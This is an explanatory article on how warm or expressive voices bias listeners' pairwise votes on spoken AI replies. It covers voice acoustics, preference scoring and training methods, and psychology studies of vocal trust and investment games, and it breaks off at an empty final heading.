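# Listener bias toward warm, expressive voices in preference ratings of spoken AI replies

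## What is a listener choosing between when two spoken replies are compared?

Developers of voice assistants often compare systems by playing people two spoken replies to the same question and asking which is better. The replies usually differ in sound as well as wording, and the sound of a voice affects how trustworthy its speaker seems. Listener bias toward warm, expressive voices is the tendency to favour a reply in these comparisons because of how it sounds. This bias matters because developers use these votes to rank their systems and train new ones.

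Suppose a person asks a voice assistant to explain quantum mechanics as if to a five-year-old. Reply A describes a world of tiny LEGO blocks that can sometimes be in two places at once until somebody looks. Reply B describes a branch of physics in which particles can act like waves and scientists calculate chances. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), a study of how ratings of AI replies change between text and speech, uses this pair to illustrate the rating task. Now suppose the listener hears reply A in an even, unhurried voice, then reply B in a quicker, livelier one, and casts a single vote.

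A vote for B could have several explanations, and the vote alone is not enough to tell which is right. The listener may have known that the LEGO answer suited a child better but still preferred listening to B. The lively voice may have made B's explanation seem clearer than it was. Or the listener may have wanted the real physics and hardly noticed the voices.

*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public arena that the data company Scale runs inside its own chat platform. Users speak a prompt during an ordinary conversation, listen to two replies, and vote for one or call a tie. They then tick what they disliked about the losing reply: the model misheard them, the answer was insufficient, or the model sounded worse. These reasons don't affect the ranking. Users must hear at least three seconds of each reply before voting, which is ample time to judge a voice but little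 time to judge an answer. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), a review of 24 studies, cites evidence that impressions of trustworthiness build up within the first 800 milliseconds.

### Delivery and content, and how to measure them

Content is the words of a reply and the information they carry. Delivery is how the reply sounds, including the voice itself, its pitch and pace, the pauses, the emphasis and the emotional tone. Prosody is a narrower term for the melody, timing, loudness and emphasis of speech.

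Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds. Researchers measure it as fundamental frequency, the number of times the vocal folds vibrate per second, in hertz. A synthetic voice has no vocal folds, but its sound wave repeats in the same way, so software can count the repetitions. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues give typical averages of 100–120 Hz for men, 200–240 Hz for women and about 300 Hz for children.

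Pitch variation is how much the pitch moves within an utterance. Speech with little variation sounds flat, and speech with a lot sounds lively. Researchers usually measure it as the standard deviation of pitch in semitones. A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, and twelve of them double the frequency. Semitones work better than hertz because people hear pitch changes as ratios, so a 20 Hz swing sounds large in a deep voice and small in a high one.

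Speaking rate is the number of syllables per second or words per minute. English speakers typically produce four to six syllables a second. It makes a difference whether the count includes pauses, as measurements of four synthetic voices by Broukhim and colleagues show:

| Voice | Mean pitch (Hz) | Pitch variation (semitones) | Words per minute | Words per minute without pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
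| Kokoro "af_heart" | 206 | 2.8 | 158 | 188 |
| Kokoro "am_michael" | 114 | 4.1 | 144 | 174 |
| Chatterbox default | 148 | 5.4 | 200 | 218 |
| Qwen3-TTS "Serena" | 254 | 3.0 | 131 | 147 |

In the quantum mechanics trial, reply A could use the first voice and reply B the third. The pitch range within one standard deviation of the mean is roughly 175 to 242 Hz for the first voice and 108 to 201 Hz for the third. The third voice is also 42 words a minute faster, or 30 when pauses are excluded.

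Finer measurements require the start and end times of each word. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) get these times from software that aligns the transcript with the recording. They can then count pauses of 0.2 seconds or longer, separate pauses between clauses from those inside them, and measure whether the pitch rises or falls over the last word. They calculate pitch variation from the pitch of whole words, so their figure is probably not comparable with those in the table.

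None of these numbers measures warmth. Broukhim and colleagues reasonably use pitch variation as a proxy for expressiveness, but a voice can be lively and still sound cold. Researchers mostly have to ask listeners whether a voice is warm.

Content and delivery also can't be separated completely, because the wording of a reply can change how it is spoken. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite formal dialogues in a spoken style, with fillers and broken-off phrases, and then voiced both versions with identical settings. The speech software produced more realistic pauses and breaths when reading the rewritten text.

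How far a developer can separate the voice from the words depends on the kind of system. Many voice agents use one component to recognise the user's speech, a language model to write the reply, and a text-to-speech (TTS) system to speak it. Their developers can change the voice without changing the words. A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and answers in speech, so a single model determines both the words and the voice.

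### From votes to a trained model

A pairwise rating is a judgment of which of two replies is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. The standard way of turning many such ratings into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a positive strength p and sets A's chance of beating B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e^s, where s can be any number, the formula becomes

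P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A has a score of 1.2 and B has a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so A should win 69% of the votes between them. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, because only the difference counts. A computer fits the scores by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable, and the formula doesn't include the reasons for those votes.

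Leaderboards often report such scores on the Elo scale from chess. In Artificial Analysis's *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people complete the same task in live calls with two models whose names are hidden, then pick the conversation they preferred.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, also reports how often each model completed its task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on its minimal setting, led the votes with 1046 points, and Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 came ninth with 908. If the scale is the conventional one, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, Gemini would again win about 69% of the votes between the two. Yet Gemini completed 74.6% of its tasks, while Grok completed 94.7%.

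Voice is only one possible reason for the mismatch between preference and success rate. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* lists 15 scenarios in which the model must take an action, such as booking a slot, and 20 that are conversation only. The success rate covers only the 15 action scenarios. A caller may also be unable to tell that a booking failed. Still, the preference ranking is a poor guide to which model completes the task.

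Developers can also use votes to train a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores replies. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r. For each pair in the training data, the developer computes a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) and adjusts the model to reduce it. With the earlier gap of 0.8, the penalty is 0.37 if the listener chose the reply with the higher score and 1.17 if the listener chose the other one. In the second case, the adjustment pushes the two scores harder toward the listener's order. After training on enough pairs, the model can score replies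 that nobody has heard.

A reward model that takes only transcripts as input cannot directly reward a voice. Lu and colleagues built a model that also takes in the audio, and trained it on about 11,600 pairs. In four-fifths of those pairs, the preferred version was by design a human recording and the rejected one was a synthetic reading of the same dialogue, so no listener voted.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The number β sets the strength of this penalty, which developers include because the reward model is accurate only for replies resembling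 those it learned from.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets by without a separate reward model. They showed that the best solution to the reinforcement learning problem ties each reply's reward to how much more likely that reply has become since the start of training. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward:

penalty = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

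Here π is the probability under the model being trained and π_ref is the probability under the starting model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the difference inside σ is about 0.14, which gives the listener's choice a probability of 53%. The penalty is still substantial, so training continues to raise the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one.

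Developers have applied these methods to speech for some time. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, generated 20,000 pairs of replies for a speech-based preference dataset, in order to teach language models to write answers that suit listening. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a much larger set,

There were 165,700 pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). *Optimizing Conversational Quality* uses ten candidate texts for each turn of a conversation and ten spoken versions of each text, so some of its pairs can differ only in delivery.

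A vote on a whole reply doesn't show whether the listener preferred its words or its sound. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain that a spoken dialogue model generates both text tokens and speech tokens, and that the log-probability of a reply is the sum over the two. Plain DPO on a winning reply therefore raises the probability of both its words and its sound, whichever of them led the listener to choose it.

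### Three meanings of "bias toward warm delivery"

Asking raters for their reasons helps only a little in finding out what decided their vote. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of TTS systems in Indian languages, describes a careful way to do it. Raters submit an overall preference, and the software locks it before showing six narrower questions about the same two clips. This stops raters from revising the vote to match their reasons, but they can still choose reasons to match the vote. To learn what decided a vote, an experimenter has to control what differs between the replies, and the right control depends on which of three things "bias" means.

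**Meaning (a)** is that the listener enjoys one voice more. This may be a legitimate preference, since someone who talks to an assistant every day has good reason to want a pleasant voice. It leads to an error only if someone later treats the vote as a judgment of the answer's content.

The evidence for (a) comes from pairs with the same words and different delivery. Girard and colleagues took 120 turns that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives and had six TTS systems speak them. Listeners heard the caller's preceding line and then two versions of the reply. Since the words were identical, a consistent preference could come only from the sound. Half the listeners chose which agent sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose which agent they would rather talk to. When one version was the actor's own recording, listeners picked the synthetic voice in 19% of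 trials on the first question and 36% on the second. The result therefore depends on the question, even when the words are the same. To establish (a) alone, the experimenter would also need to find that ratings of the content did not change with the delivery.

**Meaning (b)** is that the voice makes the content seem more accurate or helpful than it is. The direct test is to play different listeners the same words in different voices and ask them to rate only the content. Accuracy is better to rate than helpfulness, because a clear voice can make spoken instructions easier to use but cannot change whether a statement is true. An even better test would use replies with known errors, to see whether listeners catch fewer of them in a warm voice.

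A correlation between two ratings is weaker evidence. Broukhim and colleagues had listeners rate the content of the answer on one slider and the clarity and naturalness of the speech on another. When a listener's audio rating was one standard deviation higher, the content rating was 7.8 points higher on a 100-point scale. This is what (b) would produce, but the same correlation would appear if listeners gave higher audio ratings to answers they liked.

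**Meaning (c)** is that the listener rewards warmth when the situation calls for another tone. A caller reporting a stolen bank card probably needs briskness, and a cheerful voice may be wrong for someone who has just had bad news. A general taste for expressive speech is not enough to establish (c). *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), for instance, compares human listeners with automatic judges on emotional clips and matched neutral ones. A preference for the emotional clip is evidence for (a) unless the experiment also includes a situation where emotion is out of place.

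*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) uses a suitable design to test AI models as judges of spoken conversation. Each test item has one transcript, two recordings of it in different tones of voice, and two replies, each of which fits one of the recordings. To get both recordings right, a judge has to switch its choice when the tone changes, which it cannot do from the words alone. The same test would work on people. To isolate delivery, the two replies should also have the same wording, with one spoken warmly and the other plainly. Listeners who choose the warm version for both recordings would be showing (c), provided that somebody else has decided which tone each situation calls for. That decision depends on taste and culture, so it should come from a separate group of people, ideally ones in the caller's position.

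## How do pitch and speaking rate change how trustworthy and competent a speaker seems?

Listeners form an impression of a speaker's character from a single word, and on average their impressions agree. McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014), in *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*, recorded 64 Scottish students reading a telephone conversation in a neutral tone and extracted the word "hello" from each recording, producing clips of about 0.4 seconds. Each of 320 people then rated the voices on a nine-point scale for only one of ten traits, including trustworthiness, competence, warmth and dominance. This prevented a halo effect, in which a listener who has just scored a voice high for warmth also scores it high for likeability.

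To measure agreement they used Cronbach's alpha, which shows how reliable a group's average rating is. It was at least 0.88 for every trait and averaged 0.92, which is high. But a reliable average doesn't require any two listeners to agree closely. If n listeners' ratings correlate with one another at r on average, then

α = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

About 30 people rated each trait, so an alpha of 0.92 requires an average correlation between two listeners' ratings of only about 0.28. One listener's impression therefore predicts another's only weakly, even though the average of 30 is stable. Similarly, a bias too slight to predict any single vote between spoken replies should still be able to shift a ranking based on thousands of votes.

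### Two dimensions of a voice

McAleer and colleagues found that two underlying scales explained 88% of the variation between the voices, for both men's and women's voices. One is valence, which combines trustworthiness, likeability and warmth, and the other is dominance. A common interpretation is that listeners use valence to judge whether a stranger means well, and dominance to judge whether the stranger could act on those intentions.

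Among men's voices, higher-pitched ones scored higher on valence and lower-pitched ones scored higher on dominance. For women's voices, valence depended more on how the pitch changed during the word than on average pitch.

These correlations come from natural voices, which differ in many ways at once. In *The sound of trustworthiness*, Belin, Boehme and McAleer (2017) tested whether changing the sound would change the impression. Working with the men's recordings from the earlier study, they used software to blend the eight least trusted "hellos" into one voice and the eight most trusted into another. They then made nine clips that moved from one blend to the other in equal steps, with two steps beyond each blend to exaggerate the difference.

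Five hundred listeners rated the clips. Average trustworthiness rose almost in a straight line along the series, with a correlation of 0.99 between a clip's position and its average rating. The total rise was about 1.5 standard deviations of a listener's own scores. A control series made from randomly chosen women's voices produced no such rise. The correlation is based on averages, so it doesn't mean that individual listeners nearly all agreed.

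The most trusted clips began at a high pitch, dropped in the middle and rose strongly at the end. Belin and colleagues think this pitch pattern explains much of the difference in trust, but they did not test it alone, and the blending also changed many other properties.

Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer (2018), in *Judgements of a speaker's personality are correlated across differing content*, tested whether impressions from the word "hello" carry over to a sentence of two to three seconds. They had 181 listeners rate 60 speakers on both. For trustworthiness, the two ratings correlated at 0.85 for men's voices and 0.58 for women's. The findings on "hello" therefore probably apply to the opening of a spoken reply, though less reliably for female voices.

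The dimensions of valence and dominance also seem to apply to synthetic speech. *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence* found similar dimensions in ratings of artificial voices. Listeners rated higher-pitched voices as less dominant, but pitch had no significant relationship with valence.

### Warmth against competence

Psychologists also sort impressions of people by warmth, meaning good intentions, and competence, meaning ability. In natural voices, the two seem to go together. The correlations that McAleer and colleagues report between each trait and each dimension imply that warmth and competence correlate at roughly 0.4 across men's voices and 0.8 across women's.

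Changing only the pitch of a voice creates a trade-off in how listeners rate it. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2016) recorded four men and four women speaking five vowels, then made a higher and a lower version of each voice, at about 251 and 190 Hz for women and 137 and 82 Hz for men. Fifty Polish adults, 27 of them blind from birth or the first month of life, each rated either the men's or the women's voices on a seven-point scale. The averages below combine the blind and sighted groups.

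| Trait | Women, raised pitch | Women, lowered pitch | Men, raised pitch | Men, lowered pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Warmth | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

In this experiment, lowering a woman's voice made her seem about a point more competent and half a point less warm. Lowering a man's voice also made him seem more competent, but did not reliably change how warm he seemed. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues suggest that high pitch sounds feminine, which makes a woman seem warmer but has conflicting effects for a man.

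Listeners rated lower-pitched voices as more competent and trustworthy, but they rated women's voices as less warm when the pitch fell. A designer who raises the pitch of a female voice to make it warmer might therefore make it seem less trustworthy. The experiment was small, and isolated vowels give listeners little basis for judging character. Blind and sighted listeners gave similar ratings, except that pitch had less effect on how much blind listeners trusted women's voices. People evidently don't need to see speakers' faces to learn these associations.

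Listeners also prefer lower voices when they have to choose. In *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders*, listeners judged the lower-pitched of two voices more competent 61–62% of the time for male candidates and 71–76% for female candidates, and they voted for it at similar rates.

However, the effect of pitch depends on who is listening. In *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices Holds*, Anderson and Klofstad (2012) ran hypothetical elections for posts that women typically hold, using pairs of voices that differed only in pitch. Men and women both preferred the lower-pitched women. Men also preferred the lower-pitched men, but women showed no preference between the male voices. The mix of men and women among the voters could therefore change which male voice wins.

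### Positive tone, tempo and the sound of certainty

When people speak more warmly, they usually change more than their pitch. For *Angry, old, male*, Schirmer, Chiu and colleagues (2020) recorded 20 Singaporean speakers with acting experience, half young and half older, saying two neutral sentences in 13 ways, such as happy, angry, doubtful and confident. Eighty listeners rated how trustworthy each of the 520 recordings sounded. A separate group had rated how positive and how excited the recordings sounded.

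Positive recordings seemed more trustworthy, with an increase of one standard deviation in positivity raising the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.9. How excited the speaker sounded made no difference. Younger speakers earned more trust than older ones, and women slightly more than men, although the advantage for women was statistically clear for only one of the two sentences. Older listeners favoured young voices as much as young listeners did.

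Speaking rate had the largest effect on trust ratings of any acoustic measure. Every speaker said the same sentences, so a longer recording meant slower speech. A recording one standard deviation longer had about half the odds of a higher trust rating. Lower average pitch raised trust ratings slightly, again for only one sentence. Pitch variation had no effect.

The positive recordings were faster than the others, and also higher and more varied in pitch. The pitch differences did not themselves increase trust, so tempo is a more likely reason that a positive tone did. This result comes from a second analysis of the recordings, which replaced a retracted paper whose acoustic measurements had included voiceless sounds. The pitch effect emerged only after the researchers cleaned the pitch data.

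Actors produce what they think a happy or confident person sounds like. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, avoided this problem by recording made-up French words and using software to randomly alter the pitch, loudness and timing of each part of each word. Twenty French-speaking listeners heard 880 pairs, each containing two versions of the same word in the same voice. In one session they picked the version that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, they picked the one that sounded more like a lie.

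For each listener, the researchers then averaged the versions judged reliable and subtracted the average of the others to find which features of the sound had guided the listener's judgments. The results were nearly the same in both sessions. Speakers seemed more certain and honest when their pitch fell towards the end of the word, they began more loudly, and they spoke faster, though the effect of overall speed on honesty fell just short of statistical significance. Steadier pitch also helped, but average pitch did not matter.

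Listeners were mostly unaware of the vocal cues they were using. In a follow-up experiment, Goupil and colleagues asked a new group to describe how people sound when they are certain and when they are lying. Most associated certainty with a low voice and lying with a high one, although average pitch had not driven the earlier choices. This is another reason to be careful with raters' explanations for their votes.

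The same listeners also rated words to which the researchers had applied the patterns from the first experiment. Half were told that the speakers had answered questions of varying difficulty, and judged how certain each speaker was. Of these 20 listeners, 17 heard the "reliable" pattern as more certain and none heard the reverse. The other half were told that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of these 20 took the reliable pattern as a sign of honesty, but seven took it as a sign of lying, presumably because a good bluffer would sound sure. Listeners interpreted the pattern fairly consistently when judging certainty, but their judgments of honesty depended on what they thought the speaker was trying to do.

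A rising ending can make a speaker seem more or less trustworthy. Belin and colleagues' most trusted "hello" ended on a strong rise, whereas in Goupil and colleagues' experiment a rise suggested doubt. The most likely explanation is that the listeners were answering different questions. Belin and colleagues asked how ready people would be to trust the person, and a rising "hello" sounds friendly. Goupil and colleagues asked whether the speaker believed what they were saying. That second kind of trust seems more relevant for an assistant stating a fact.

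### What holds up across studies

The 24 studies that Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed include much of the work described so far, and together they show no consistent effect of pitch. A count of the results in the review's summary, leaving out experiments that measured the listener's own voice or only the range of pitch, comes out as follows:

| Voices | Lower pitch more trustworthy | Higher pitch more trustworthy | No clear effect | Depends on what is said |
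|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers (11 studies) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Machine voices (7 studies) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The results for machine voices look more consistent, but two of the four studies that favoured higher pitch also made the voice faster, and one of those also made it louder. The other two used only young British women's voices in investment tasks. In the study where the effect of pitch depended on the words, listeners trusted lower-pitched men more when they said something kind and higher-pitched men more when they said something hostile. A higher voice may have made the hostility less threatening.

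The evidence for speaking rate is more consistent than for pitch. Of seven studies that varied or measured speaking rate, five found faster speech more trustworthy. One found no effect, and the results of the last, on mental wellness advice, leaned towards a slower, quieter voice. That exception is plausible, since people seeking such advice may prefer a calm listener to a fast-speaking expert.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "trustworthy", which only six of the 24 studies defined clearly. A listener could take it to mean kind, truthful or reliable, and one pitch need not suit all three.

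Language matters too, although its effect is less clear. Baus, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages*, repeated the "hello" study with 64 Spanish speakers saying "hola". Spanish listeners' ratings again fell into valence and dominance, but none of eight acoustic measures, including average pitch, predicted either one. When other Spanish listeners heard the original Scottish "hellos", their ratings fell into the same two dimensions.

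Baus and colleagues also report that pitch had the opposite effect on these listeners, with higher-pitched Scottish men seeming more dominant. They may have misread the statistics. In that analysis, dominance correlates negatively (−0.72) with the second dimension, so voices that score high on it sound less dominant. Higher-pitched men scored high on it, which would mean that they seemed less dominant to Spanish listeners, just as they had to Scottish ones. Baus and colleagues themselves mention the flipped dimension as a possible cause of the reversal. The lack of any acoustic effect for "hola" is stronger evidence that findings from one language may not transfer to another.

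### Ratings and forced choices

The review also points to the rating method as a source of conflicting results, and this bears directly on votes between spoken replies. English-language studies where listeners scored one voice at a time tended to favour higher pitch. A study by Tsantani and colleagues, where listeners chose between two versions of a voice, favoured lower pitch. Yet that study reused 33 of McAleer and colleagues' "hello" recordings, with the pitch shifted by 20 Hz.

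Individual ratings and forced choices measure different things. A listener who rates voices one at a time can give two of them the same score, and each score reflects the whole voice and the listener's general readiness to trust people. A forced choice removes the effect of that readiness, but it requires listeners to choose even when the difference is trivial. A listener who would hardly notice a 20 Hz difference in pitch in a voice heard alone may also well notice it when comparing two versions of the same word.

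But format can't be the whole explanation, because Oleszkiewicz and colleagues used a rating scale and still found that lower pitch sounded more trustworthy. Their experiment and the forced-choice study both compared versions of the same voice at different pitches, while McAleer and colleagues compared different people, whose voices differ in much besides pitch. A higher-pitched man may also speak in a friendlier way, and listeners may be responding to that. This is a guess, and it doesn't neatly fit Schirmer and colleagues' results, in which lower pitch helped slightly even though the recordings were unaltered. To settle the matter, an experimenter would need to ask one group to score a set of voices and another to choose between the same voices.

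In pairwise votes on speech systems, the voter makes a choice, as in the forced-choice study, but usually between two different voices, as in the original "hello" study. Because these votes match neither design fully, a pitch preferred in either kind of experiment may not win votes. A voice that wins side by side also may not be the one people would trust most when they hear it alone, which is how they normally use an assistant.

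Even a modest preference for one voice would produce a large gap on a leaderboard. When listeners judged male candidates' competence, they chose the lower-pitched of two voices 61% of the time. If people comparing otherwise equal replies did the same, the lower voice would gain about 78 points on the conventional Elo scale. At 76%, the highest figure for female candidates, it would gain about 200. These figures only illustrate scale, because listeners in those experiments were picking the more competent speaker, while people who compare assistants also consider the answers.

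Single votes would still be inconsistent. Goupil and colleagues repeated a tenth of their pairs without telling listeners, who made the same choice 70% of the time when judging certainty and 66% when judging honesty, compared with 50% expected by chance. People who hear only a difference in delivery often contradict themselves, so a few votes are weak evidence of which delivery they prefer.

All of these listeners were judging a speaker, not an answer, and most of the clips contained nothing that could be right or wrong.

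### Do the impressions track real honesty or ability?

There is little evidence that listeners' impressions of trustworthiness and competence from the voice are accurate. None of the experiments on trustworthiness described here compared the ratings with how honest or able the speakers were. McAleer and colleagues call the accuracy of first impressions questionable. They note that earlier research compared impressions with speakers' descriptions of themselves and their acquaintances' descriptions of them, and found moderate agreement at best, for only a few traits, such as dominance and honesty. Schirmer and colleagues did not test whether trust impressions from the voice are valid and leave that question for future work.

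Certainty is a partial exception. Goupil and colleagues cite research in which speakers produced the reliable-sounding pattern when they were more certain and more competent, even when nobody was listening. They think hesitant prosody is a by-product of mental effort, much as shivering is a by-product of cold. If so, a listener who hears doubt in a person's voice is often right. But a speaker can be certain and wrong, and a liar can imitate certainty. Research has found no feature of speech that reliably reveals lying.

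Even this limited link can disappear when the voice is synthetic. The "hello" that listeners trusted most in Belin and colleagues' study was a computer-generated exaggeration of eight men's voices, so there was no real speaker whose character could match the impression. In a voice agent with a separate text-to-speech component, the developer can choose a brisk voice with falling endings. That voice will sound equally assured whether the answer is right or wrong, unless the developer has made the delivery depend on how reliable the answer is.

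## Does a smiling or warm voice earn trust that the speaker's conduct does not?

A misleading voice would do little harm if listeners stopped trusting it once the speaker let them down. To test whether they do, researchers have had people play repeated money games with partners who speak in a smiling or a neutral voice. In one experiment, smiling partners kept a small advantage even when they were stingy. Later experiments found no overall advantage in people's behavior, although people often say they trust a warmer voice more.

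### How a smile sounds

The throat and mouth form a tube whose resonances, called formants, strengthen some frequencies of the voice more than others. Merchie, Ranty and colleagues (2024) explain in *Emotional contagion to vocal smile* that smiling stretches the lips and shortens the tube, which raises the formants and makes the voice sound brighter. Pitch is separate from formants, but people often raise it too when they smile.

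Listeners can detect a smile from the formants alone, but only barely when the smile is faint. Merchie and colleagues used software to make smiling and unsmiling versions of neutral sentences. The smiling filter raised the frequencies of the first two formants and strengthened the second, third and fourth. Twenty-five listeners told the two versions apart 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

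Sensors on the listeners' faces showed that the cheek muscle used in smiling was more active after smiling sentences than after unsmiling ones, whether or not the listener identified the smile. Activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together varied with the listener's answer. A faint smile can therefore affect listeners who don't identify it, but the cheek response doesn't show that the smile changed their judgment. Nor is the response needed to recognise a vocal smile, since autistic adults in *Vocal smile is recognized but not embodied in autistic adults* did so without it.

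Natural smiles are easier to hear and change more of the sound. For the doctoral thesis *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, Torre (2017) recorded four women reading sentences normally and then again in an amused voice, using funny videos to make the amusement genuine. Listeners rated the amused recordings 4.9 for happiness on a seven-point scale and the normal ones 3.4. The amused recordings were also higher in pitch (206 Hz against 191 Hz) and slightly faster.

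### The investment game

Asking people whether they trust a voice shows only what they say. The investment game, which Berg and colleagues devised in 1995, measures trust by how much money people are willing to hand over. A round of Torre's version works like this:

1. The player receives some money, say £10, and hears the partner speak a sentence.
2. The player invests part of it, say £5, and keeps the rest.
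3. The experimenter triples the investment, so the partner receives £15.
4. The partner sends some of that back. If the partner returns £9, the player ends the round with £14. If the partner returns £1.50, the player ends with £6.50.

Each game lasted 20 rounds with the same partner, and players did not know the number in advance. The partner was a computer program that played recorded speech and followed a fixed schedule of returns. A "generous" partner returned 120% to 240% of the investment, averaging 180%. A "mean" partner returned 0% to 120%, averaging 60%, so players lost about 40p of each pound they invested with one.

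Torre, Goslin and White (2020) report in *If your device could smile* that players trusted a smiling voice more, and continued to do so as they saw more of their partner's conduct, even when the partner proved untrustworthy. Torre's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 108 players, mostly female students. Each played one game with a smiling partner and one with a neutral partner, so a player's general willingness to take risks would have affected both games. One partner had a standard southern English accent and the other a Birmingham accent.

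After each game, players also rated the partner on four statements: that she was sincere, was honest, was interested in talking to them and wanted their trust. The averages were as follows.

| Measure | Smiling voice | Neutral voice | Generous partner | Mean partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment per round | £4.58 | £4.38 | £5.63 | £3.31 |
| Rating after the game (1–7) | 4.61 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 3.55 |

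Conduct mattered far more than voice. Generosity raised the average investment by £2.32, while a smiling voice raised it by 20p. In players' ratings of their partners, the smile's effect was about a third as large as that of conduct, so voice seems to have influenced ratings more than investments.

Players invested £3.41 per round with mean partners who had a smiling voice and £3.20 with those who had a neutral one. At the mean partner's average rate of return, the extra 21p would lose the player about 8p a round. The difference came entirely from the southern accent, where the smile raised investments from £2.84 to £3.27. Players invested £3.56 with the mean Birmingham partner whether she smiled or not. With generous partners, the smile made no reliable difference.

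This pattern surprised Torre, who had drawn on a theory that a smile from someone who is cheating you should backfire. A later paper, *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence* (Torre, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021), suggests that timing may explain the result. A smile after a betrayal looks like gloating, but these players heard the smile before each decision, when it could still make them hope their partner would cooperate this time.

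### How firm is the lasting advantage?

The result is weaker than the 2020 paper's summary suggests. Because of a technical fault, all the players with a generous Birmingham partner heard one woman, and all those with a mean Birmingham partner heard a different woman. When Torre analysed only the southern games, the smile had no significant effect. That analysis used only half the data, so it could easily have missed a difference of 20p. But the test that found an effect for mean partners treated about 2,140 rounds as independent, although they came from only about 107 games, which makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is.

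The schedule of returns also complicates the claim that trust survived bad behaviour. Investments with mean partners fell in the first half of the game and rose in the second, which Torre attributes to players' reluctance to give up on cooperation. However, the mean partner returned 45% of the investment on average in the first ten rounds and 75% in the last ten, so players may have noticed that she was becoming less mean. They did not face steadily worsening evidence. The schedule can't explain the smile's advantage, because it was the same for both voices.

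It is also unclear which kind of bias the game measures. Players said they liked the smiling voices more, which is a preference for the voice itself, meaning (a). They could have invested more because they enjoyed the partner's company or hoped the partner would behave better, without misjudging the partner. Torre, Carrigan and colleagues cite a simulated trial in which people gave smiling defendants lighter sentences but thought them just as guilty, so people can evidently be lenient towards someone who smiles without holding a mistaken belief about them.

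The ratings come closer to meaning (b), in which the voice makes content seem better than it is. Most of the partner's sentences encouraged trust, and some promised to return more money, which a mean partner generally failed to do. Players still rated smiling partners higher, whether the partners were generous or mean. But the rating combines honesty with interest in talking, and an amused person may really sound more interested. Nobody asked the players whether they believed any particular promise.

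### A cheerful voice that attracted no extra money

Torre also worked on a second version of the game, without the promises. For *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) recorded a man with a standard southern accent saying short phrases such as "Hello, it's me" in a cheerful voice and a neutral one. The cheerful recordings were much higher in pitch, at 160 Hz compared with 117 Hz. Listeners who heard only the cheerful voice rated its trustworthiness 5.3 on a seven-point scale, while a separate group who heard only the neutral voice rated it 4.2.

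Eighty other people then played 20 rounds, each with one voice and one kind of partner. They could invest up to 10 units a round.

| Partner | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.46 |

The cheerful voice made no significant difference. Knight and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor and found the results about ten times more probable if the voice had no effect than under their model in which it did. In the first round, before players knew anything about the partner's conduct, those who heard the cheerful voice invested slightly more (6.15 units against 5.70), but this comparison was inconclusive.

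These results count strongly against a large effect, but not against one as small as Torre's, so the two experiments may not conflict. Given how much individual investments varied, the true effect of the cheerful voice could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 units less invested to 1 unit more.

If Torre's and Knight's results do differ, the words spoken are a likely reason. Knight and colleagues point out that Torre's partners talked about trust and money, so a warm voice could make a promise more reassuring, whereas the phrase "Get ready" in Knight's study contains no promise. Contrast may also matter, because Torre's players heard a smiling voice and a neutral one in successive games, while Knight's heard only one voice. People who vote between spoken replies also hear two voices in succession, and the replies usually make claims, so Torre's design is closer to their situation in both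 respects.

Trust ratings predicted behaviour poorly. Listeners rated one voice more than a point higher on a seven-point trust scale but did not invest measurably more with its speaker.

### Advice from a smiling face and voice

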